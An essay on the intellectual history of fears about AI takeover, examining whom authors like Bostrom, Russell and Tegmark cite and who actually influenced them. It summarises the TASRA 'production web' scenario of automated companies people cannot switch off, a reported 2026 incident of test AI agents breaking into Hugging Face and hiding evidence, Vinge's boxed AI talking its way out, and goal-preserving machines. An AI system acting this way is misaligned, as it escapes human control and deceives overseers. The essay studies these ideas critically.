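"TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" (2023) includes a story about a "production web". Companies begin to use software that advises managers, and the managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that automate faster make deals faster and sell more cheaply, so the others have to follow or close. Soon, automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing are trading mostly with one another and need nothing from people. Each pursues a blend of profit, size and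 status that it learned from human business leaders. People live better for a while, but by the time they notice that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on the companies too much to switch them off.

No single machine takes over in this story, and nobody gives one machine a foolish order. Good's chain of machines designing better machines has only a small part, when engineering software begins to upgrade the management software. Turing's machines, which sharpen their wits on one another, don't appear.

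Butler is a much closer match. He argued in 1863 that people already spent their lives tending machines, and that machines would become dominant through a sort of unplanned evolution. Critch and Russell make a similar point about dependence using a species of ant that feeds on acacia trees, loses the ability to digest anything else, and ends up guarding the trees. They could have quoted Butler here, but they cite him only for being early.

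Critch and Russell make even less use of Wiener. Much of the danger in the story comes from speed, since the automated companies deal with one another faster than boards, auditors or regulators can follow. Wiener had warned about speed in 1960, but Russell left that part of Wiener's sentence out in 2019, and in 2023 he and Critch cite the same article only for its point about the purpose put into the machine. By then Wiener was known for that one point, and they didn't go back to see what he had said about speed.

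This suggests that the paragraph is there mainly because academic papers have a related-work section. Removing it would not change the argument. The paragraph still gives readers the exact texts and dates, and it is more honest than many lists because it puts the recent literature right after the old.

### The call for a ban in 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than a pause and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The demand, made in its Statement on Superintelligence, itself cites no precursor. Five Nobel laureates signed the statement, and the institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

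A suitable precursor would have been hard to find. FLI had relied on Good in 2014 and on its public web page, but Good wanted the machine built in 1965, and by 1998 he thought nobody could prevent the takeover. Turing didn't ask anyone to do anything, and Wiener asked mainly for more careful thought. Of the usual names, only Butler proposed getting rid of the machines, and he later argued the opposite. Russell had also explained in *Human Compatible* why he thought a ban on general-purpose AI was unlikely to work.

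The precursors are easier to cite in a call for concern or more research, because all of them can be read as supporting the view that machines might become powerful and that this deserves some thought. Fewer of them support a demand the more specific it is.

### A Greek column of September 2026

By September 2026, anyone could cite staff at the companies building AI as authorities for the fear of extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. Journalists writing about these events still cited Turing, however.

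Petros Papakonstantinou's column for the Athens newspaper *Kathimerini*, which the Greek news site Dnews reprinted, begins with Turing's work on the theory of computing and then turns to Turing's 1948 report to Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Papakonstantinou finds some of the report's predictions chillingly ominous, and quotes the lines about machines outstripping our feeble powers and taking control.

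These words come from Turing's 1951 Manchester radio talk. The talk was called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, and his 1948 report for the laboratory was called *Intelligent Machinery*, so the similar titles probably explain the mistake. Misdating the idea by three years hardly matters, but readers of the column will think that Turing put the prediction into an official document for a government laboratory. He made it at the end of a talk for a discussion programme, after saying that he was assuming thinking machines to be possible "for the sake of argument".

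Papakonstantinou also leaves out the mention of *Erewhon*, as Muehlhauser had in 2012. Scholars who think Turing was teasing his listeners rely heavily on that mention and on the occasion. Without either, a reader has no reason to suspect a joke. No one invented any words, but dropping the last clause and giving the wrong date made a remark that scholars still argue about read as a solemn official forecast.

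Besides Turing, he lists Marvin Minsky and HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an unusual selection that omits Wiener and Good. He says, without giving a source, that Minsky was certain in 1970 that robots would dominate us and hoped that, if we were lucky, they would keep us as pets. Outside the specialist literature, writers evidently choose whichever people and films their readers are likely to know, rather than keeping to the same three names.

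Papakonstantinou uses Turing, Minsky and Kubrick to lead up to the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his account, about 1,200 agents took part in the attack and made elaborate efforts to hide the evidence.

He wasn't trying to frighten anyone, though, and thinks it very likely that the latest predictions of doom will prove exaggerated. He gives more weight to jobs, students copying their work, and the water and electricity that data centres use. He also asks why the heads of the AI companies all called for a slowdown at the same time, and reports the suspicion that they wanted to keep out competitors. He recalls that Musk and Altman set up OpenAI because they thought Google irresponsible, and that people who thought OpenAI irresponsible left to found Anthropic. He suggests that each group believes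 AI is safe only in its own hands.

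## The influences that the lists leave out

A columnist in Athens can begin with Turing because readers know his name. Bostrom, Tallinn, Tegmark, Russell and Musk seem to have got the idea from other sources, mostly mailing lists, blogs, novels and one another. The evidence is much stronger for Bostrom and Tallinn than for the other three.

### Bostrom among the transhumanists

In 1989 Bostrom, a teenager in Sweden, took a library book of nineteenth-century German philosophy to a forest clearing and decided to devote his life to study. Ough (2025) tells the story in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter that draws on interviews with Bostrom and his colleagues. Bostrom later took degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In his spare time he wrote to and met transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to improve the human body and radically lengthen life.

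Bostrom joined the Extropians mailing list in 1995. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that this was where Bostrom learned about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), copying minds into computers, and AI. In 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

Bostrom's first philosophical publication, *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), gives some idea of his influences. He wanted philosophers to ask how much better we could predict things if a human-like mind ran a million times faster. He also wanted to know whether anyone could program a superintelligence to be good, and whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions against manipulation. Vinge had argued in 1993 that a confined machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would talk its way out. That is closer to Bostrom's questions than anything in Good's 1965 paper, where Good relies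 on the machine to tell us how to control it. Bostrom may well have got Vinge's ideas from the mailing list, where they were a staple, although two people could independently pick a round number like a million.

Yudkowsky was on the same list as a teenager, and he and Bostrom often corresponded. More likely than not, they got the subject from the same place and influenced each other later, since the dates don't fit very well with Yudkowsky having persuaded Bostrom. Bostrom was asking how to make a superintelligence good in 1997. Yudkowsky had published an enthusiastic essay on the singularity the year before, at 17, but didn't set out his ideas on friendly machines at length until 2000.

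The later influence is easier to show. Bostrom became an adviser to the Singularity Institute after 2004. He and Yudkowsky then co-wrote a chapter for a Cambridge handbook before *Superintelligence* came out.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky started with familiar problems, such as a bank's algorithm that turns down black applicants even though it isn't given anyone's race. They began their discussion of superintelligence with Good's intelligence explosion, which they called the "classic hypothesis". They cited Vinge for the idea of a human-like mind that runs much faster, and Yudkowsky's own work for ways of picturing a machine cleverer than us. They didn't mention Turing or Wiener in that part. This is about as fair as a short account can be, because it credits both Good, who had the idea, and the people who worked on it after him.

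Good supplied only the starting point. Bostrom and Yudkowsky went on to argue that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would then probably kill people, which he doesn't want now. Citing Omohundro, they argued that a machine that can rewrite itself would probably protect its goals for the same reason, so its first goals could matter for a very long time. They also imagined that Archimedes had built a lasting machine with the morals of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. If we build such a machine, we will be in his position, because we can't tell which of our moral views our descendants will find appalling.

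Ough sees the joint work as a sign that Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas had entered academia. Yudkowsky had no formal education after high school, so co-writing a chapter with an Oxford professor gave him a standing he couldn't easily have gained alone.

Bostrom at first worked mainly on subjects other than AI. His institute at Oxford focused mostly on human enhancement in its early years and turned towards AI in the early 2010s. *Superintelligence* began as a book about catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until it became the book's main subject. Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, wrote in 2012 that the forthcoming book would summarise and organise a decade of published and unpublished work by researchers at his institute and Bostrom's. He had a reason to claim some of the credit, but he wrote this two years before the book became a bestseller, and its bibliography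 supports his claim.

### Tallinn, Tegmark, Russell and Musk

In "Dissident Messages", his chapter in *Possible Minds* (2019), Tallinn recalls how Yudkowsky persuaded him. He had been following Yudkowsky's blog, and in March 2009 the two met at a restaurant in California and talked for four hours. What Yudkowsky told him, he says, came to dominate his later work. In the same chapter, Tallinn cites Turing, Wiener and Good as pioneers who had given the warning long before, but he does not include Yudkowsky in that list.

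Manifold, a podcast presented by the physicist Steve Hsu, introduces Tallinn as a co-founder of FLI and the Cambridge centre, and as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Whatever influence Yudkowsky had on him therefore helped direct money to both organisations that warn about advanced AI and companies that build it.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark leads up to his precursors with a conversation he had with Russell in Paris. That conversation can't have started his concern about AI, because he had already founded FLI with Tallinn. Tallinn, who had been worried for five years by then, is a more plausible source, as are the thinkers Tegmark names alongside Turing and Good. But Tegmark doesn't say in the book that any of them persuaded him.

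Russell had closer ties to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, than readers of *Human Compatible* might guess. A MIRI guide to essays on thinking machines, published on the Future of Life Institute's website, lists Russell, Omohundro and Tallinn as MIRI advisers. This doesn't show that MIRI convinced Russell, because people often advise organisations whose views they already share.

The evidence about Musk is his public recommendation of *Superintelligence* and his later donation to Bostrom's institute, a gift that Ough describes as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of research on AI and extinction, quotes Musk's 2014 remark that AI was "our biggest existential threat". He may have borrowed the word from Bostrom, who had made "existential risk" a technical term in 2002, though "existential" is a common word.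 Musk clearly admired *Superintelligence*, but he may have been worried about AI before he read it, since people tend to recommend books they already agree with.

### Good on Bostrom, Yudkowsky on Tallinn

The four tests of influence give quite different results for these two pairs.

| Test | Good's influence on Bostrom | Yudkowsky's influence on Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| Did he read it before he formed the view? | Unknown | Yes, he read the blog before the 2009 meeting and co-founded both institutes after it |
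| Does he say that it mattered? | Not in *Superintelligence* | Yes |
| Did he borrow specific terms or arguments? | Yes, "intelligence explosion" and the reasoning behind it | Yes, by his own account he took up Yudkowsky's message |
| Would he have lacked the view without it? | Probably not, since he had the mailing list and Vinge | Probably, at least for some years |

Bostrom borrowed from Good, but possibly second-hand, since Vinge quotes Good's passage. Without Good's paper, Bostrom would have needed another name for the intelligence explosion and might have understood it less clearly, but he would still have spent the late 1990s among people who talked about superintelligence.

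However, an old text can convert somebody. Muehlhauser read Good's paragraph before he had heard of transhumanism or the singularity, and recalled thinking, "That changes everything." He easily passes the first two tests. He later ran the Singularity Institute and commented on Bostrom's manuscript, so Good may have influenced the book through him.

Yudkowsky influenced FLI less than he influenced Tallinn. FLI had five founders, and with *Superintelligence* about to appear, Tegmark might have started something like FLI anyway. But Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico conference, and the priorities paper cited six of MIRI's technical reports, so both the money and some of the ideas can be traced to Yudkowsky.

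Yudkowsky in turn credits his conversion to page 47 of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*, where Vinge wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, the world will pass beyond our understanding. Yudkowsky recalled knowing at once that he would spend the rest of his life on this. He and Tallinn have each described what converted them, and their accounts trace a line of influence from Vinge to Yudkowsky to Tallinn. Nothing comparable connects Turing or Wiener to any of the authors.

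### How it looked to a doctoral student in 2016

Some people in the field described its recent history quite differently from the famous books. Jan Leike, who was finishing a doctorate at the Australian National University, wrote in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that worries about AI had reached the mainstream media "Through Yudkowsky's and, more importantly, Bostrom's efforts". He later spent a period at Bostrom's institute and then helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback.

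Leike also wrote that Vinge was the first person to recognise AI as an existential risk. That is wrong, because in 1959 Good had already raised the possibility that humanity would be exterminated. But it shows that Leike, a well-read student, thought of Vinge as the founder. He cited Good's 1965 paper only as the first of eleven works on the intelligence explosion, so he credited Good with describing the mechanism but not with warning of the danger.

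Leike thanked MIRI for enabling him to run workshops, and several friends for encouraging him to read more of Less Wrong. Despite these ties to Yudkowsky's circle, he ranked Bostrom above Yudkowsky because Bostrom's careful book "gave the topic credibility". Yudkowsky had helped to popularise the danger earlier, when fewer people were prepared to listen.

### The kinds of influence that go missing

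The most serious omission is the mailing lists and the Singularity Institute, where many of the ideas originated. According to Muehlhauser, people on the Extropians list and its successor SL4, which Yudkowsky started, discussed Friendly AI long before the academic publications. They also discussed an "oracle" that only answers questions and a "nanny" AI that would hold back more dangerous machines. Mailing lists are hard to credit, though, because dozens of people may have contributed to an idea, the early messages were private, and scholarly publishers prefer citations with a chapter and page number.

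Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil are missing for a different reason. Precursor lists include people who stated the concern, and Kurzweil mostly didn't. His 1990 book on intelligent machines doesn't mention the risk. In a later book he had an imaginary reader ask whether we were risking the survival of the human race to expand our minds, and answered, "Yeah, basically." Moravec saw the danger and still thought we should build the machines. Yet hopeful writers can also lead people to fear AI, and a list of early warnings can't show that influence. Yudkowsky was excited about AI before it terrified him, and he founded his institute to build it. He would have had no reason to worry about such machines without first believing that they were coming and would matter more than anything else.

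Vinge's case is odder because he did warn people. Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark all knew his work, but they mostly mention him for the word "singularity", which Bostrom rejected. He had more influence by frightening or exciting the people who later persuaded others.

That influence also came partly through fiction. The page that converted Yudkowsky is in a book of Vinge's stories, and Yudkowsky had read a lot of science fiction as a child. Fiction writers sometimes had the ideas first. In his 1935 story "The Machine", John W. Campbell described a thinking machine that people had set to design a better one. It progressed slowly at first, then faster and faster as it improved itself. Good made the same argument in his best-known paper thirty years later.

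Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that we shouldn't give computers certain tasks even if they can do them. Wilks contrasts him favourably with Bostrom because Weizenbaum at least built the program he warned about. But there is no sign that Weizenbaum led any of the five to their concern, so the lists leave him out as a critic rather than as an influence. His worry was also different, because ELIZA was neither clever nor out of control and the danger came from the people who trusted it.

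In 1949, the physicist Douglas Hartree described a calculation that could go wrong because nobody had told the machine how to handle negative values. A human operator would have made the small adjustment without thinking. Hartree advised programmers to take a "machine's-eye view" of their instructions, and admitted that this was harder than it sounds. He made much the same point as Wiener did in 1960 about machines following instructions literally, and he based it on practical experience with computing.

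Bostrom and Yudkowsky considered engineering and gave a reason for setting it aside. The designers of a nuclear reactor list what could go wrong inside it, such as a failed valve, and make sure that none of these failures causes a disaster. They argued that nobody can make such a list for a machine that will work in thousands of situations its designers never imagined, so one would have to check what the machine is trying to do. This is a good argument against relying on a list of failures, but a weaker one against safety engineering as a whole, because safety engineers also study accidents in which every part worked as intended and the parts interacted badly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky cited no work of that kind in the passage.

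### Five explanations for the omissions

Scholars normally cite the first person to state an idea, a convention that explains why Good appears so often but doesn't explain the rest of the lists very well. Authors cite Good's 1965 paper although his 1959 paper came first and contained a clearer warning, and hardly anyone cites Campbell. The convention also doesn't require authors to leave out later work. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for example, cited Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky within two pages.

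A better defence is that a list only shows how early an idea was stated. "Turing said this in 1951" is true regardless of who persuaded the author citing him, and most of the lists claim no more than that. Readers may still infer influence, as some historians do. Burden (2023) writes in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the speculative arguments of the twentieth century "have had a profound influence on later thinkers". That is plausible for Good and Vinge, but nobody has produced evidence that Turing's remarks about machines taking control had such an influence.

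The names of famous dead people appear mainly in writing for the general public, so the writers probably cited them partly to gain credibility with that audience. They certainly wanted credibility with AI researchers too, but they seem to have thought that other things would work better. FLI's 2015 letter cited the AAAI panel and not Good, and the contest entrant who introduced Good as a codebreaker didn't recommend the paragraph for machine learning researchers.

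The fourth explanation is that the authors didn't want readers to associate them with a circle that had a poor reputation. In *Our Final Century*, Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe", and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to carry off the faithful. Rees later helped to found the Cambridge centre with Tallinn. Leike complained that serious researchers had avoided human-level AI for decades and that "crackpots", whom he didn't name, had mostly filled the gap.

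People inside the circle worried about this too. Muehlhauser's longer history, posted in 2012, gave Yudkowsky his own section, which covered his childhood, his test scores and the books he had read. One Less Wrong reader laughed out loud at the heading and thought it premature to put Yudkowsky in "the pantheon of history". The reader suggested naming the section after his ideas instead, because "people accuse us of worshipping Eliezer, and this is exactly why". Another compared the tone to a high school history textbook. A third said the history had reduced their hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent.

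The first reader objected to telling Yudkowsky's life story, not to crediting him, and the proposed heading would have kept his contributions. Still, the exchange shows that his own supporters thought naming him too prominently could do harm, and an author writing for strangers had more reason to be cautious. But Bostrom and Tegmark both credited him openly. Caution fits only Russell well, who kept him in the endnotes, and Russell treated his own co-author Hadfield-Menell in much the same way. No author has admitted to leaving Yudkowsky out to protect appearances.

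Finally, some authors may have reached their views independently. Russell has the strongest claim to this, since his textbook had raised the question of what happens if AI succeeds five years before the Singularity Institute was founded. If outsiders only made him take his own question more seriously, he had little influence to acknowledge. Tallinn does not claim to have reached his views independently, and has no grounds to. Bostrom was early, but he was already a member of the mailing list, so at most he was independent of Yudkowsky, not of the group.

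No single explanation covers all the books. The second explanation accounts for most of the wording, and the fourth may explain where Russell put the names. Yudkowsky had also set an example for these writers, as he was worse at citing his predecessors than any of them. In January 2006 he wrote that as far as he could tell there were "no existing major works to cite". Muehlhauser named more than thirty works that Yudkowsky could have cited in his 2001 book-length text on friendly machines, including three papers by Good. Yudkowsky's influence on Tallinn was not based on a careful reading of the early warnings.

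### The rival histories

Several historians and critics have tried to trace the origins of the concern. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) trace the race to build general AI to seven related ideologies. Bareis and colleagues list these as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good) and longtermism (the view that our effects on the distant future matter most). Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics.

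The first part of this account fits the historical record much better than a lineage from Turing to Bostrom. Bostrom co-founded a transhumanist association, Yudkowsky called himself a singularitarian, and both were Extropians. Ough, who admires Bostrom, gives the same history more warmly.

The claim about eugenics needs more support. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist, so transhumanism does have a connection with the eugenics movement. But this doesn't show that anyone learned to fear AI from him. Gebru and Torres's claim should have to pass the same tests as the claim that Turing inspired FLI, even though eugenics is a less flattering influence.

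Grouping people together can also hide their disagreements. Bareis and colleagues write that Musk, Bostrom, Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, all come from the longtermist movement. They also call Andreessen an accelerationist, someone who wants technology to advance faster, whereas Bostrom wrote a book asking people to solve the control problem first. Gebru and Torres could reply that both sides believe superhuman machines are coming and will decide our future. That is true of many of them, and it helps explain how Tallinn could fund both the warnings and the companies.

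Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, focuses more on how the ideas changed. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021) traces transhumanists' shift from the confident libertarianism of the early Extropians to a preoccupation with human survival. Yudkowsky made this shift, as did Bostrom's institute. Taillandier explains that people who wanted to live for ever became the most afraid of extinction because they thought they had the most to lose. Her account is less useful for understanding Russell, who came from inside the AI profession.

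In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the AI safety community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, which reinforce one another. For example, a competition that CAIS ran in 2022 paid people on the forums to write arguments for beliefs that most of them already held. The criticism has some force because few fields offer prizes for the most persuasive case that the field matters, even if every new field recruits students and gives out prizes.

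Wilks looks instead to films and novels, and argues that science fiction was a motive behind *Superintelligence*. He sees the computer HAL 9000 in Bostrom's account of a machine that cooperates while it is weak and strikes when it is strong. HAL was the only one of its kind on the ship, was good at everything and had a fixed goal that it kept from the crew. This is only a resemblance, and Wilks admits that Bostrom doesn't mention science fiction at that point. Bostrom had also warned in 2002 of a "good-story bias", which leads people to overestimate the chances of scenarios that would make a good film. He and Yudkowsky repeated the warning in their joint chapter, and added that Asimov's laws of robotics were a plot device that had to fail for there to be any stories. Bostrom could have absorbed HAL anyway, but Yudkowsky's own account of reading Vinge is much better evidence that fiction shaped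 the field. Wilks also thinks that Yudkowsky had "much influence" on Bostrom, which is easier to prove than any influence from HAL.

The short history that Burden wrote with Clarke and Whittlestone includes more of these people than most. It divides the story into speculation before 2000, more formal work in the 2000s, and a third period after *Superintelligence*, when researchers began doing many more experiments. Turing, Good and Vinge belong to the first period, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom take up most of the second. The section on early ideas leaves out Wiener. The chapter covers arguments more than people, so it explains what Yudkowsky proposed but does not mention that Tallinn read his blog.

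### Does it matter where a concern came from?

A belief can be true whoever first held it, so critics who mention transhumanism to discredit the fear of AI are making the same mistake as supporters who mention Turing to dignify it. If Yudkowsky got his fear from a book of stories, that is no more an argument against it than Turing's fame is an argument for it.

Agreement is stronger evidence when people form their views separately. If one person persuades twenty-nine others to fear AI, one mistake could account for all thirty views. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and some of their early colleagues belonged to the same mailing list, and Tallinn got his concern about AI from one of them, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than if each had come to fear AI separately.

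Turing and Wiener wrote decades before the Extropians existed, so they can't have got the worry from them. Their texts can properly be cited as independent support, but only for the fairly modest claim they share, that machines might escape the control of the people who made them.

Bareis and colleagues are unsympathetic to the extinction argument, but they too find that tracing its ideological roots doesn't settle whether the predicted futures are plausible. In the 81 peer-reviewed papers they examined, they found many bold claims with little support, including several that depend on machines becoming conscious. One author expected AI to develop motivations once it became aware of its "own mortality". Their method left out books and MIRI's technical reports, where most of the influential arguments appeared. Russell's argument about the coffee machine doesn't require the machine to be aware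 of death. To refute it, a critic would have to show that people won't build such machines or could easily correct them, whether Russell got the idea from Wiener, Omohundro or a campus novel.
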